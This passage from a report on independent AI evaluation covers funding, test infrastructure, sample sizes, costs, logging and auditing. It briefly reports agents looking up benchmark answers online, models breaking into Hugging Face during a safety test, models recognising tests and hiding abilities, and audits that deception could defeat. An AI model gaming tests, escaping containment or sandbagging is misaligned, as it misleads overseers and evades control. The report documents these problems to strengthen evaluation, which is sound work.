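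Epoch responded by preparing a held-out set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such agreements. Its client list now describes OpenAI's payments for developing FrontierMath and for two further projects in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data. Two philanthropic organisations have also funded parts of the work. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a version with open problems.

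These changes do more to fix the secrecy than the dependence on OpenAI. Readers can now take OpenAI's role into account, but disclosure doesn't give other developers equal access. A funding agreement could do that by giving every developer the same sample problems and no others. OpenAI might have paid less under those terms, and Epoch would then have had to find another funder to make up the difference.

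### Donors who own AI shares

A donor who has never worked for an AI company may still own part of one. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects to Anthropic's closeness to Coefficient Giving, which it says recommends where about a third of AI safety funding goes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises concerns about the growing wealth of Anthropic's staff, some of which may go to the organisations meant to oversee the company. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through donations and careers. Many of these donors and evaluators come from that movement.

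A more direct link on Epoch's donor list is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. That is about 1% of the donations whose amounts Epoch publishes, so Epoch could easily manage without it.

A donor can have a large financial interest in an evaluator's findings even when its grant is small. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $10 million a year and owns $1 billion of shares in a company the evaluator tests. If a damaging report lowered the share price by 2%, the donor would lose $20 million, twice the yearly grant. Even if the donor said nothing, an evaluator that knew of the shareholding might choose a safer topic or soften its wording.

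Donors' fears about AI could also bias an evaluator, perhaps more than their financial interests could. Many of these donors give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they may prefer evaluators who find that AI is advancing quickly or behaving dangerously. If a donor with these fears is also a shareholder, the two motives could conflict. METR reported that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which a shareholder might dislike, but that doesn't show what METR would do if a major donor objected.

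*Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that medical research has required disclosures, independent review boards and competing sources of money, and that AI safety has no such safeguards. The second claim is too sweeping, because some evaluators have set rules for themselves. METR refuses donations from frontier companies' staff, tries to avoid conflicts of interest and, in its assessments, discloses any that remain. Apollo excludes staff who have a financial interest. The field lacks an outside body that makes everyone follow such rules and checks that they do.

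METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. METR now declines them all, and so loses some of the people best able to give. The ban doesn't by itself cover former employees or outside investors, who can own just as many shares.

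Evaluators can also own shares in AI companies. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio, explaining that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This hedge makes sense because demand for measurement will probably grow if AI booms, but it also means that Epoch's reserves could fall after a report that disappointed investors. Epoch discloses the investments, which is a good start. If it also published their size, readers could judge whether they were large enough to matter. Holding a broad stock-market fund instead would keep some of the hedge while reducing Epoch's exposure to the companies it tests.

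A complete ban on donors with AI shares would be hard to operate because most large endowments and pension funds own some through ordinary stock-market funds. It would be more practical for an evaluator to publish every large donor's known holdings in the companies it tests and cap the share of its budget that comes from people with concentrated stakes. If Epoch had capped any single donor at half of its donations, it would have had to refuse most of the money it has received, so capping every donor's share, regardless of their holdings, would be realistic only with more donors.

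### Comparing the ways to pay

The table compares five sources of funding. Its assessments of customers and insurers are the least certain, because those two groups have paid for little public testing of AI so far.

| Source | Independence from developers | Scale | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | High, unless donors hold large stakes in AI companies | Tens of millions of dollars | Fast | Low when one donor dominates |
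| Government grants and contracts | High, but politicians may favour some findings | Potentially very large | Usually slow | Changes with budgets and governments |
| Compulsory levy on developers | High if developers can't choose the tester | Large, even at a low rate | Slow to start, because it needs a law | High once in place |
| Direct payment by developers | Low if the developer chooses the tester | Large | Fast | Low, because a client can leave |
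| Customers, investors and insurers | High, but they may keep results private | Unknown | Fast for narrow questions | Depends on demand |

Philanthropy is the quickest way to start new independent testing. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer initial proposals within two weeks, which few governments could match, but it limited its grants to two years. Tracking models over time requires an evaluator to run comparable tests for much longer than that, with staff whose jobs are secure.

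A levy would be better suited to routine work. Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent income scaled up to a full year, at $65 billion in October 2026, and OpenAI's at $40 billion. A levy of 0.02% on the combined $105 billion would raise

$105 billion × 0.0002 = $21 million a year.

Anthropic would pay $13 million of this and OpenAI $8 million. The total is slightly less than Coefficient Giving's October grant to Epoch and would be enough to run FrontierMath Erdős on about 1,000 models. It would not fund a large inspectorate, but the rate could rise a long way with little effect on the companies, since raising $100 million would take less than 0.1% of their revenue. The six leading Chinese AI companies have a combined annualised revenue of about $11 billion, so including them would add only $2.2 million at the lower rate, assuming a government outside China could collect it.

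With a levy tied to revenue, the testing budget would halve if an AI boom ended and revenue halved, just when investors most wanted to know which claims had been exaggerated. Lawmakers could instead fix the budget first and divide it among the companies, roughly as the PCAOB does with its fee. They would also have to exempt small developers and decide what counts as AI revenue at a company like Google.

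Deciding who spends the money is the harder problem. If the companies sat on the board that chose the evaluators, they would regain much of the control the levy was meant to remove. If a minister chose them, an evaluator could lose its contract for an unwelcome finding about a favoured national company. The Gujarat design avoids some of this by choosing at random among qualified testers. That leaves nobody to lobby once the list of testers is settled, though people would still fight over who is on it.

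Direct payment is the easiest to arrange and suits developers who want private help before releasing a model, but it is a poor basis for findings that the public has to trust. A law that required AI companies to undergo audits but let them choose and pay their auditors would recreate the market that Duflo and colleagues found to be largely corrupt.

Customers seem to have the right incentives, since a bank that buys a weak model bears the loss. A large bank may test a model on its own work before buying, but it has no reason to share the results with its competitors. Some investors already pay for research on AI, and Epoch's clients include the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Insurers could do more if they covered losses caused by AI systems, because they would want accurate tests to set premiums and could offer discounts to companies that passed. But they would learn little about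 dangers that no policy covers, such as a rare catastrophe too large for the insurer to cover.

No single funding source suits every kind of testing, so it makes sense to use several. A levy could pay for reruns of standard benchmarks and for random repeat checks. Philanthropists could keep paying for new kinds of test and for research that would embarrass a government. An evaluator with several funders would also be less afraid of losing any one of them. Until a levy exists, the most useful change would be for more donors to support the evaluators that now depend on a single donor.

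### Does forecasting research deserve its share?

Funders can spend more on testing without spending more on forecasting. The essay *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that effective altruists have put close to $100 million into forecasting and achieved little with it. For about a year, its author was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, and so would gain status if others thought forecasting was useful.

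The money went to organisations including the Forecasting Research Institute, which received tens of millions of dollars, and Metaculus, which receives millions every year. The author argues that donors to other causes can point to hens that no longer live in cages or lives saved from malaria, but donors to forecasting can't name an important decision that it demonstrably improved. If forecasts were useful, the author would expect funders to mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they have paid for platforms and software instead. The essay attributes the continued funding to a culture in which forecasting is an enjoyable game that makes people feel productive.

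The institute's chief executive replied that many of its effects are confidential, but that its research has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials. In one public example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that most existing AI benchmarks would soon saturate, and this prediction partly inspired Coefficient Giving's call for better capability evaluations. So forecasting has already helped direct some money into testing.

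The chief executive also conceded that the institute's research would be much more helpful if it identified which experts to trust. The reply compares the institute with organisations such as Epoch, whose benefits are also widely spread and hard to measure. A commenter objected that the defence relies almost entirely on AI, and that influencing a decision doesn't show that the decision improved.

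The author answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the confidential examples are false. Donors who have seen those examples can judge much better than everyone else. The same is true of people who have seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

The $100 million is also a poor guide to the value of testing AI forecasts, because it covers forecasting on every subject and much of it paid for platforms. Prediction markets can attract commercial money. According to the essay, Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. But these markets are less useful for the questions on which governments most need help, which are about what a policy would do or about dates many years away. Few traders want to lock up their money for that many years.

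Checking influential forecasts has been far cheaper than running platforms. A review like titotal's would cost less than 0.5% of Epoch's October grant, even at a hundred times the $1,000 that AI Futures Project paid its critics. A funder who accepted most of the essay's criticism could stop paying for new platforms and still pay for detailed critiques of the forecasts that governments and investors use.

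## What measurement infrastructure independent testing needs

Besides funding, an evaluator needs tasks that the models haven't seen, software to run them, a model that stays the same during the test, and people to set a human standard. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), teams often build much of this from scratch because few document what they already have. Sharing this infrastructure would make later tests cheaper and help testers check one another's results.

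### Tasks that developers haven't seen

A held-out set consists of test items that a benchmark's makers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. It also helps to detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on similar private ones. Coefficient Giving asked applicants for its benchmark grants to keep a representative private set and measure that difference.

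Many benchmarks for AI agents lack a suitable held-out set. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Ghosh, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 17 benchmarks. Seven had no held-out set, and five of the other ten held out the wrong kind of task. For example, a benchmark meant to show that an agent can use any website should hold out whole websites, not just new questions about familiar ones.

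A private set also has to be large enough. Epoch AI's held-out set for FrontierMath has 50 problems. If a model solves about half of those and about half of 300 problems that its developer has seen, the difference between the two scores has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. Even if seeing the problems raised the model's score by ten points, an outsider couldn't tell the gain from chance.

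Evaluators who run a private test have to reveal the questions to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI says that developers' own services often give weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, so evaluators may avoid them for private benchmarks. If the model is closed, though, there may be no other host. Evaluators can still ask for a contract that forbids the company from keeping the questions, and they can retire each question after a few uses.

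Another solution is to run the models where the test data is held. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on hidden data in a secure environment (Bordoloi 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. It doesn't initially cover coding, hacking or AI research, which most forecasts and safety policies are about.

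Even private tasks become less useful as models improve and questions leak. Agents with web access sometimes find the answers online, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. Sarma and colleagues suggest replacing questions every month, or having software generate new tasks during the test. Generating tasks works better for puzzles and short programming exercises than for open-ended research. Whenever testers replace tasks, they should run several models on both the old and new sets, or they won't know whether a change in scores came from the models or the tasks.

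Harder tasks take longer to saturate. Coefficient Giving looked for tasks that take world-class experts days or more, preferably with partial credit. Partial credit can separate two models before either can finish a task. But these tasks can be expensive to make. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The flaws for a 50-task benchmark would cost $2.5 million to $5 million.

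### How many tasks a comparison needs

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its makers could have chosen, so part of any gap between two models is luck. Suppose both models succeed on about half of the tasks. With n tasks each, and independent results, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.5 / n). The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a 3-point gap to exceed the margin, each model needs

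n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 2,100 tasks.

Few benchmarks are that large. Testers can manage with fewer tasks by giving both models the same ones and comparing the results task by task. A task that both models solve, or both fail, doesn't help to show which is better. What matters is D, the share of tasks that only one of the two solves, and the formula becomes approximately

n = D × (1.96 / 0.03)².

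If two models each score near 50% and their results are unrelated, D is 50%, and the comparison again requires 2,100 tasks. If the models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so that D is 20%, about 850 tasks are enough. The table gives the margins for several benchmark sizes.

| Number of tasks | A benchmark of that size | Margin, independent results (points) | Margin, paired results with D = 20% (points) |
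|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 20 | 12 |
| 68 | FrontierMath Erdős | 17 | 11 |
| 198 | GPQA Diamond | 10 | 6 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 4 |
| 2,100 | | 3 | 2 |

These are minimum sizes. If the true gap is exactly 3 points, the measured gap will exceed a 3-point margin only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the true gap, testers need roughly twice as many tasks, about 4,400 for independent results or 1,700 for paired ones.

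The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent of one another. METR's 228 tasks came from 79 families of related tasks, so they provide less evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would.

Repeated runs can't replace additional tasks. GPT-6 Astra's repeated success on the same two FrontierMath Erdős conjectures is good evidence that it can solve those two, but weak evidence about how it would do on another 68 or whether it is better than a model that solved none. If two equally good models solved two conjectures between them, the same model would solve both about half the time.

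NIST's statistical guidance on this, AI 800-3, recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Shared software and published settings

A shared evaluation harness makes testers less likely to mistake a difference in software for a difference between models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another.

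AISI released its testing harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. Inspect runs multi-step tests, scores them and keeps detailed logs. More than 240 people have contributed to it. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR has built its testing platform on Inspect.

A harness also needs a safe place to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. AISI has since published much of its method in an Engineering Playbook, which covers isolating untrusted code, auditing researchers' calls to AI companies' services, and hosting the largest open-weight models. The playbook could save a new institute months of work, though someone would still have to fund the computers and engineers.

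Sharing tests is harder than sharing the software that runs them. Inspect's companion collection, Inspect Evals, grew from a few examples to more than 120 benchmarks in two years, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all reliable and compatible. *About the Register* explains that since 8 May 2026 contributors have had to host new tests themselves and register them with a short file. Updating one test can no longer break another, and contributors don't have to wait for a long quality review. But the register may now list a test that has failed some quality checks, so users have to read the check results.

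Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested many agents under the same conditions, using nine models and nine benchmarks of coding, web use, science and customer service. Before the team built its harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and running it could take weeks more. The team cut the running time to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Only two of the nine benchmarks had previous results for at least four of these models with the same agent software.

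The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* is no longer current. Princeton University's SAgE team has paused adding new models so that it can measure how reliable agents are, according to the leaderboard's website, and the top entries all date from 2025. The team's results also show the limits of standard agent software. When the team replaced its own software with Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better at reproducing scientific papers that the team declared the benchmark solved. The model scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected the grading.

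Official guidance now covers the basics. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, published its own best practices in July. The NAAIMES practices leave out how to build a test, how to interpret the results and the special problems of testing agents, for which the network refers readers to NIST, METR and others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on how unreliable agents can be.

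Many testers still don't report basic settings. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 published results in 31 formats. On average across the formats, only 23% of results included the temperature and only 27% identified the service that ran the model. Publishing these settings takes almost no effort, so funders and journals could reasonably require it.

### Models that stay the same

A tester can repeat an old measurement only if the model is still available. METR couldn't remeasure some of the models on its chart because they were no longer publicly available. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swapped a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without telling users. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could by default supply versions compressed to different degrees under one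 name.

Evaluators can usually repeat an old test on an open-weight model, because anyone can save a copy and run it years later. For closed models, they depend on the developer. A developer could promise to keep every released version available to evaluators for, say, five years, and to announce any change. Evaluators could also rerun a small set of questions every month to look for changes, although a set that small would reveal only large ones.

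Evaluators who test models before release have less time and capacity. Axios reports that some now get days instead of weeks, and that several testers often share one connection with a usage cap. METR needs at least one to two weeks for its standard measurement. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these limits to the fact that access is voluntary, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wants testing to begin during training because a dangerous model could do harm before its release. Companies would then have to give evaluators access for months.

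### What the computing costs

FrontierMath Erdős has only 68 problems, but at up to $300 each, testing one model can cost $20,400. The table compares this with other agent tests, using prices that Ghosh and colleagues collected in April 2026. The last column multiplies each cost by eight to cover the repeated runs needed to check whether an agent succeeds consistently.

| Test | Tasks | Cost of one run per model or agent | Cost of eight runs |
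|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $0.19 to $77 | $1.50 to $620 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software) | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | $32 to $12,800 |
| GAIA (web research) | Not given | $7.80 to $2,829 | $62 to $22,600 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning) | 75 | About $5,500 | About $44,000 |
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 20 | About $9,500 | About $76,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (open problems) | 68 | At most $20,400 | At most $163,200 |

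Repeating a test can change how useful an agent appears. On a customer-service benchmark, one agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but only 25% of tasks in all eight runs. A business that needs the same task done correctly every day would care more about the 25%.

Precision gets expensive as tasks get longer. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Detecting a 3-point gap takes 2,100 tasks, which would cost about $4,000 per model at that price and about $630,000 at $300 per task. Paired comparison would reduce the larger figure to $255,000 if the models disagreed on 20% of tasks, but that is still too much for most university groups.

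Testers can shrink simple question-and-answer benchmarks a great deal. Researchers have estimated models' scores on MMLU's 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%, using 100 questions chosen by studying which ones earlier models got right. This works as long as new models succeed and fail in similar patterns and no developer trains on the chosen 100. For agents, the best comparable method cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, by keeping the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts completed. Ghosh and colleagues found no general method for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

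Testing in stages is the best available response to rising costs. Every new model can take a cheap test, and only those that score near the top need the expensive one. Evaluators should also publish costs alongside scores, because spending more doesn't reliably improve scores. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and agent software scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171.

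### Timing people on long tasks

A score of 40% means little without knowing how people would do on the same tasks. Human baselines provide that comparison, and METR needs them to calculate its time horizons, but they take a lot of skilled labour. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. METR usually uses about four people per task, which would raise the cost to about $32,000. A set of 30 such tasks would cost almost $1 million, and many of the programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

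A shortage of long tasks makes the results unstable. METR's Joel Becker put the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to 8 or 20 hours.

Testers can avoid waiting for people to finish by giving people and AI the same fixed amount of time. METR's RE-Bench allows eight hours for each of seven research problems and compares how much progress each side makes. Experts made 71 attempts, or up to 568 hours of work. Testers could use a one-week limit instead, although they would learn little about projects where the hard part comes in the third month. They could also time the stages of a long project separately, but would then miss mistakes in an early stage that ruin a later one.

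Experts are scarce as well as expensive. AI systems can do the first check of a benchmark's questions, leaving experts free to write tasks and settle disputed answers. Evaluators should publish how long people took on each task in enough detail for others to reuse the data, including failed attempts and each person's experience. ErnestScribbler needed that information to check the slope of METR's trend.

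### Complete logs in a common format

A log of what a model did on each task can reveal problems that a total score hides. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search their logs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. In a simulated airline test, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The logs also revealed a data leak in one agent's software that made its results invalid, so the team had to discard runs on which it had already spent a significant amount.

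Reading the logs is slow because the 21,730 attempts contain 2.5 billion tokens. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

Testers also need a common format so that other people can use their logs. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched one called Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Each record identifies who ran the test, whether they had built the model, how they accessed it, which settings they used and how they calculated the score. A second file can hold every question and answer. Software converts results from Inspect and two other common harnesses into the format. By May the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. When two testers get different results, the database keeps both.

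Batzner and colleagues used the format to find out why a repeated test gave different results. They reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford collection, and compared each answer with the official record. In one benchmark, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the two runs had used different questions. In another, the official record contained only empty answers from one model, all marked wrong, so anyone who saw only the totals would have thought the model was bad at reasoning.

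The format can't recover settings nobody recorded, and it doesn't yet fully support tests with images or several agents. It also has competitors, including OpenEval, which organises results around individual questions. EvalEval Coalition members have given testers a reason to contribute by letting them display their scores on a model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that reusing the results of expensive tests just once would save more money than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. Some of them helped create Every Eval Ever, so they have an interest in its success. But the basic argument is convincing, because a company, a university and an auditor may all pay for nearly the same run. Paired comparisons also become much cheaper when a tester can download the other model's results for each task.

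Publishing logs can spoil a test because the logs contain the tasks and often the solutions. The Princeton team encrypts its logs to stop automated programs from collecting them as training data. Anyone can download the script that decrypts them, so encryption wouldn't stop a developer who wanted the answers. For private tasks, evaluators could publish the scores for each task and show the full logs only to people who agree not to share them.

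Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so their scores may not show how they will behave in use. The best available responses are to build tests from real work and to keep monitoring models after release. A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, so once testers have ruled out cheating, a high score is better evidence that a model can do something dangerous than a low score is that it can't.

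### Records for testing forecasts

Testing forecasts requires less infrastructure. The first requirement is public code, because it allowed outsiders to find the bug that had moved AI 2027's median date by nine months. Forecasters should also publish the data and the exact version of the code behind each forecast, so that later changes don't erase the original.

A shared record of assumptions would help reviewers compare models. Each entry would list a quantity, such as the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, the value each forecaster used, the evidence for it and the date. When someone published a better measurement, reviewers could see which forecasts it affected and rerun them. With such a record, they could have spotted, without rereading a long report, that Biological Anchors' figure for algorithmic progress was too low. They could also see whether forecasts that agree all took the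 same number from the same study.

Forecasters should agree on the rules for deciding a question's outcome before anyone answers it. "Will a model score 80% on FrontierMath?" is not precise enough, because correcting the benchmark raised every model's score. The question has to specify the version, the harness, the budget per problem and whose measurement counts. It also needs a backup source and a named person to settle disputes, in case the benchmark closes or a company changes its definitions. OpenAI changed its definitions in the middle of the 2025 survey, which left one question in doubt.

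Answering some of the most useful questions requires data that only AI companies have. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Determining whether that has happened would require an agreed way to measure it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and compares how hard they are to collect. Companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power and how much of their research budget goes to capital. Recording how researchers spend their time or running trials that compare people with AI would take more work.

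Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting for some of these measures, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals would not fully protect trade secrets, because with only a few large companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the others. Outsiders also couldn't use the totals to check any one company's claims. In the meantime, researchers can estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

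### What each kind of test needs

The costs below leave out any shared infrastructure that the tester would have to build first.

| Kind of test | Access | Money | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a benchmark | A fixed version of the model | From under $1 to about $20,000 per agent run | Hours to weeks | Tasks, harness, settings and results for each task |
| Checking a benchmark for errors | Questions, answer keys and grading software | AI use, plus pay for experts | Weeks to months | Models' answers and logs |
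| Reanalysing published results | None beyond the published files | The analyst's time | Weeks to months | Results for each task, human times and release dates |
| Testing a forecasting model | Public code | $1,000 in rewards for AI 2027's critics, plus their unpaid time | Weeks to months | Assumptions, their sources and past values |
| Scoring forecasts | Archived predictions | Little | A year or more | Resolution rules and outcomes |
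| Running a trial with people | Models, volunteers and a workplace or laboratory | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Months | Completion times, outcomes and records of AI use |
| Checking a formal proof | Proof files | A computer with enough memory, about 100 gigabytes for the Riemann proof | Minutes for the fastest checker | A correct formal statement of the theorem |
| Testing a model before release | The unreleased model, with high usage limits | Computing and specialist staff | Weeks, though companies may allow only days | Full logs and the developer's own scores |
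| Assessing a company from inside | Staff, internal records and the right to publish | About half a person-year for METR at Anthropic | Eleven weeks in that case | Internal scores, headcount, computing power and AI use |

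## Which institutions could do the testing, and what the law requires

Anyone with a little money can rerun a benchmark on a public model. To test an unreleased model or read a company's internal records, an outsider needs the company's consent or a law that requires the company to give access. So the choice of institution depends on what access it can get, whether it can make a company act, and whether it can publish a bad result without losing its access or budget.

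### Five possible homes for testing

Specialist evaluators currently get the deepest access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

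NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI let the evaluators in voluntarily.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was off for a week and Apollo had no logs to prove it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.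 The confirmation rule stops Apollo from repeating one employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

Universities have less access but more freedom. Academics found the flat stretch in METR's data and 63 wrong answer keys in MMLU without a company's permission. Universities are less suited to routine testing, because researchers get more credit for inventing a method than for running the same benchmark on another model. Princeton has already paused adding new models to its agent leaderboard.

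Government institutes can work with classified information, which matters for tests involving weapons. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release, but they rely on developers' cooperation. American reviewers have had access to proprietary models and have tried to bypass their safeguards, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*.

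The American centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been informally reporting to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). That could damage trust in its findings, especially when it ranks Chinese models behind American ones. Outsiders can at least rerun its tests on Chinese models with public weights, and institutes in other countries could check its work. NAAIMES links ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, and has shifted its focus to the science of evaluation.

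Private auditors may soon get more of the work. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord centres on independent audits and internal controls, and leaves the US with self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

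A consortium could set common terms for all of these testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. If every major evaluator insisted on these conditions, a company couldn't reject one and hire another that asked for less. But because the standard is voluntary, a company can still look for an evaluator that doesn't follow it.

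| Institution | Access now | Authority over companies | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators | Public models, and internal access by agreement | None | Losing access, or depending on one donor |
| Universities | Mostly public models and data | None | Companies can close researchers' accounts |
| Government institutes | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Little, because testing is voluntary | Political pressure |
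| Private auditors | Whatever each contract allows | None until a law requires audits | Clients choose and pay them |
| Consortium of evaluators | Whatever its members negotiate | None, but it can set shared terms | Its members' ties to the industry |

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that use non-public information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one system can be misleading about the rest. A company's main product may be well controlled while a riskier internal model is not. A system may change after the audit, or safe components may become unsafe when combined. Thieves could also steal the model's weights from a poorly protected research server, even if the public service is secure.

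The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Length | Access | Confidence it supports | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | The audited system has no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
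| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, logs, computing records and staff interviews | The areas examined work as the company says | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Conclusions about the company are very likely true | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
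| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Conclusions hold even if the company tries to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain. Yearly AAL-2 audits of the six companies in the White House accord would cost $6 million a year at $1 million each, less than a third of what a 0.02% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise.

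METR's assessment at Anthropic doesn't exactly match any one level. It lasted eleven weeks and included staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would. But AAL-2 auditors also rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models.

The levels describe how thoroughly auditors examine a company, but nobody has measured how often auditors at each level reach the right answer. A test could plant known faults in a company's records and systems and count how many the auditors find. If AAL-2 teams found nine out of ten and AAL-1 teams found three, buyers would have a much better idea of what they get for the higher price of an AAL-2 audit.

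### A shared body for benchmark scores

*Frontier AI Auditing* is about safety and security, so an auditor who followed it would have little reason to check a company's mathematics score. A proposal from May 2026 would cover such scores by having outside organisations run all the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model.

Published scores are often hard to compare even when they come from the same developer. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It later averaged scores over five runs for Opus 4.5 and 25 runs for Opus 4.6, and turned on reasoning for Opus 4.6.

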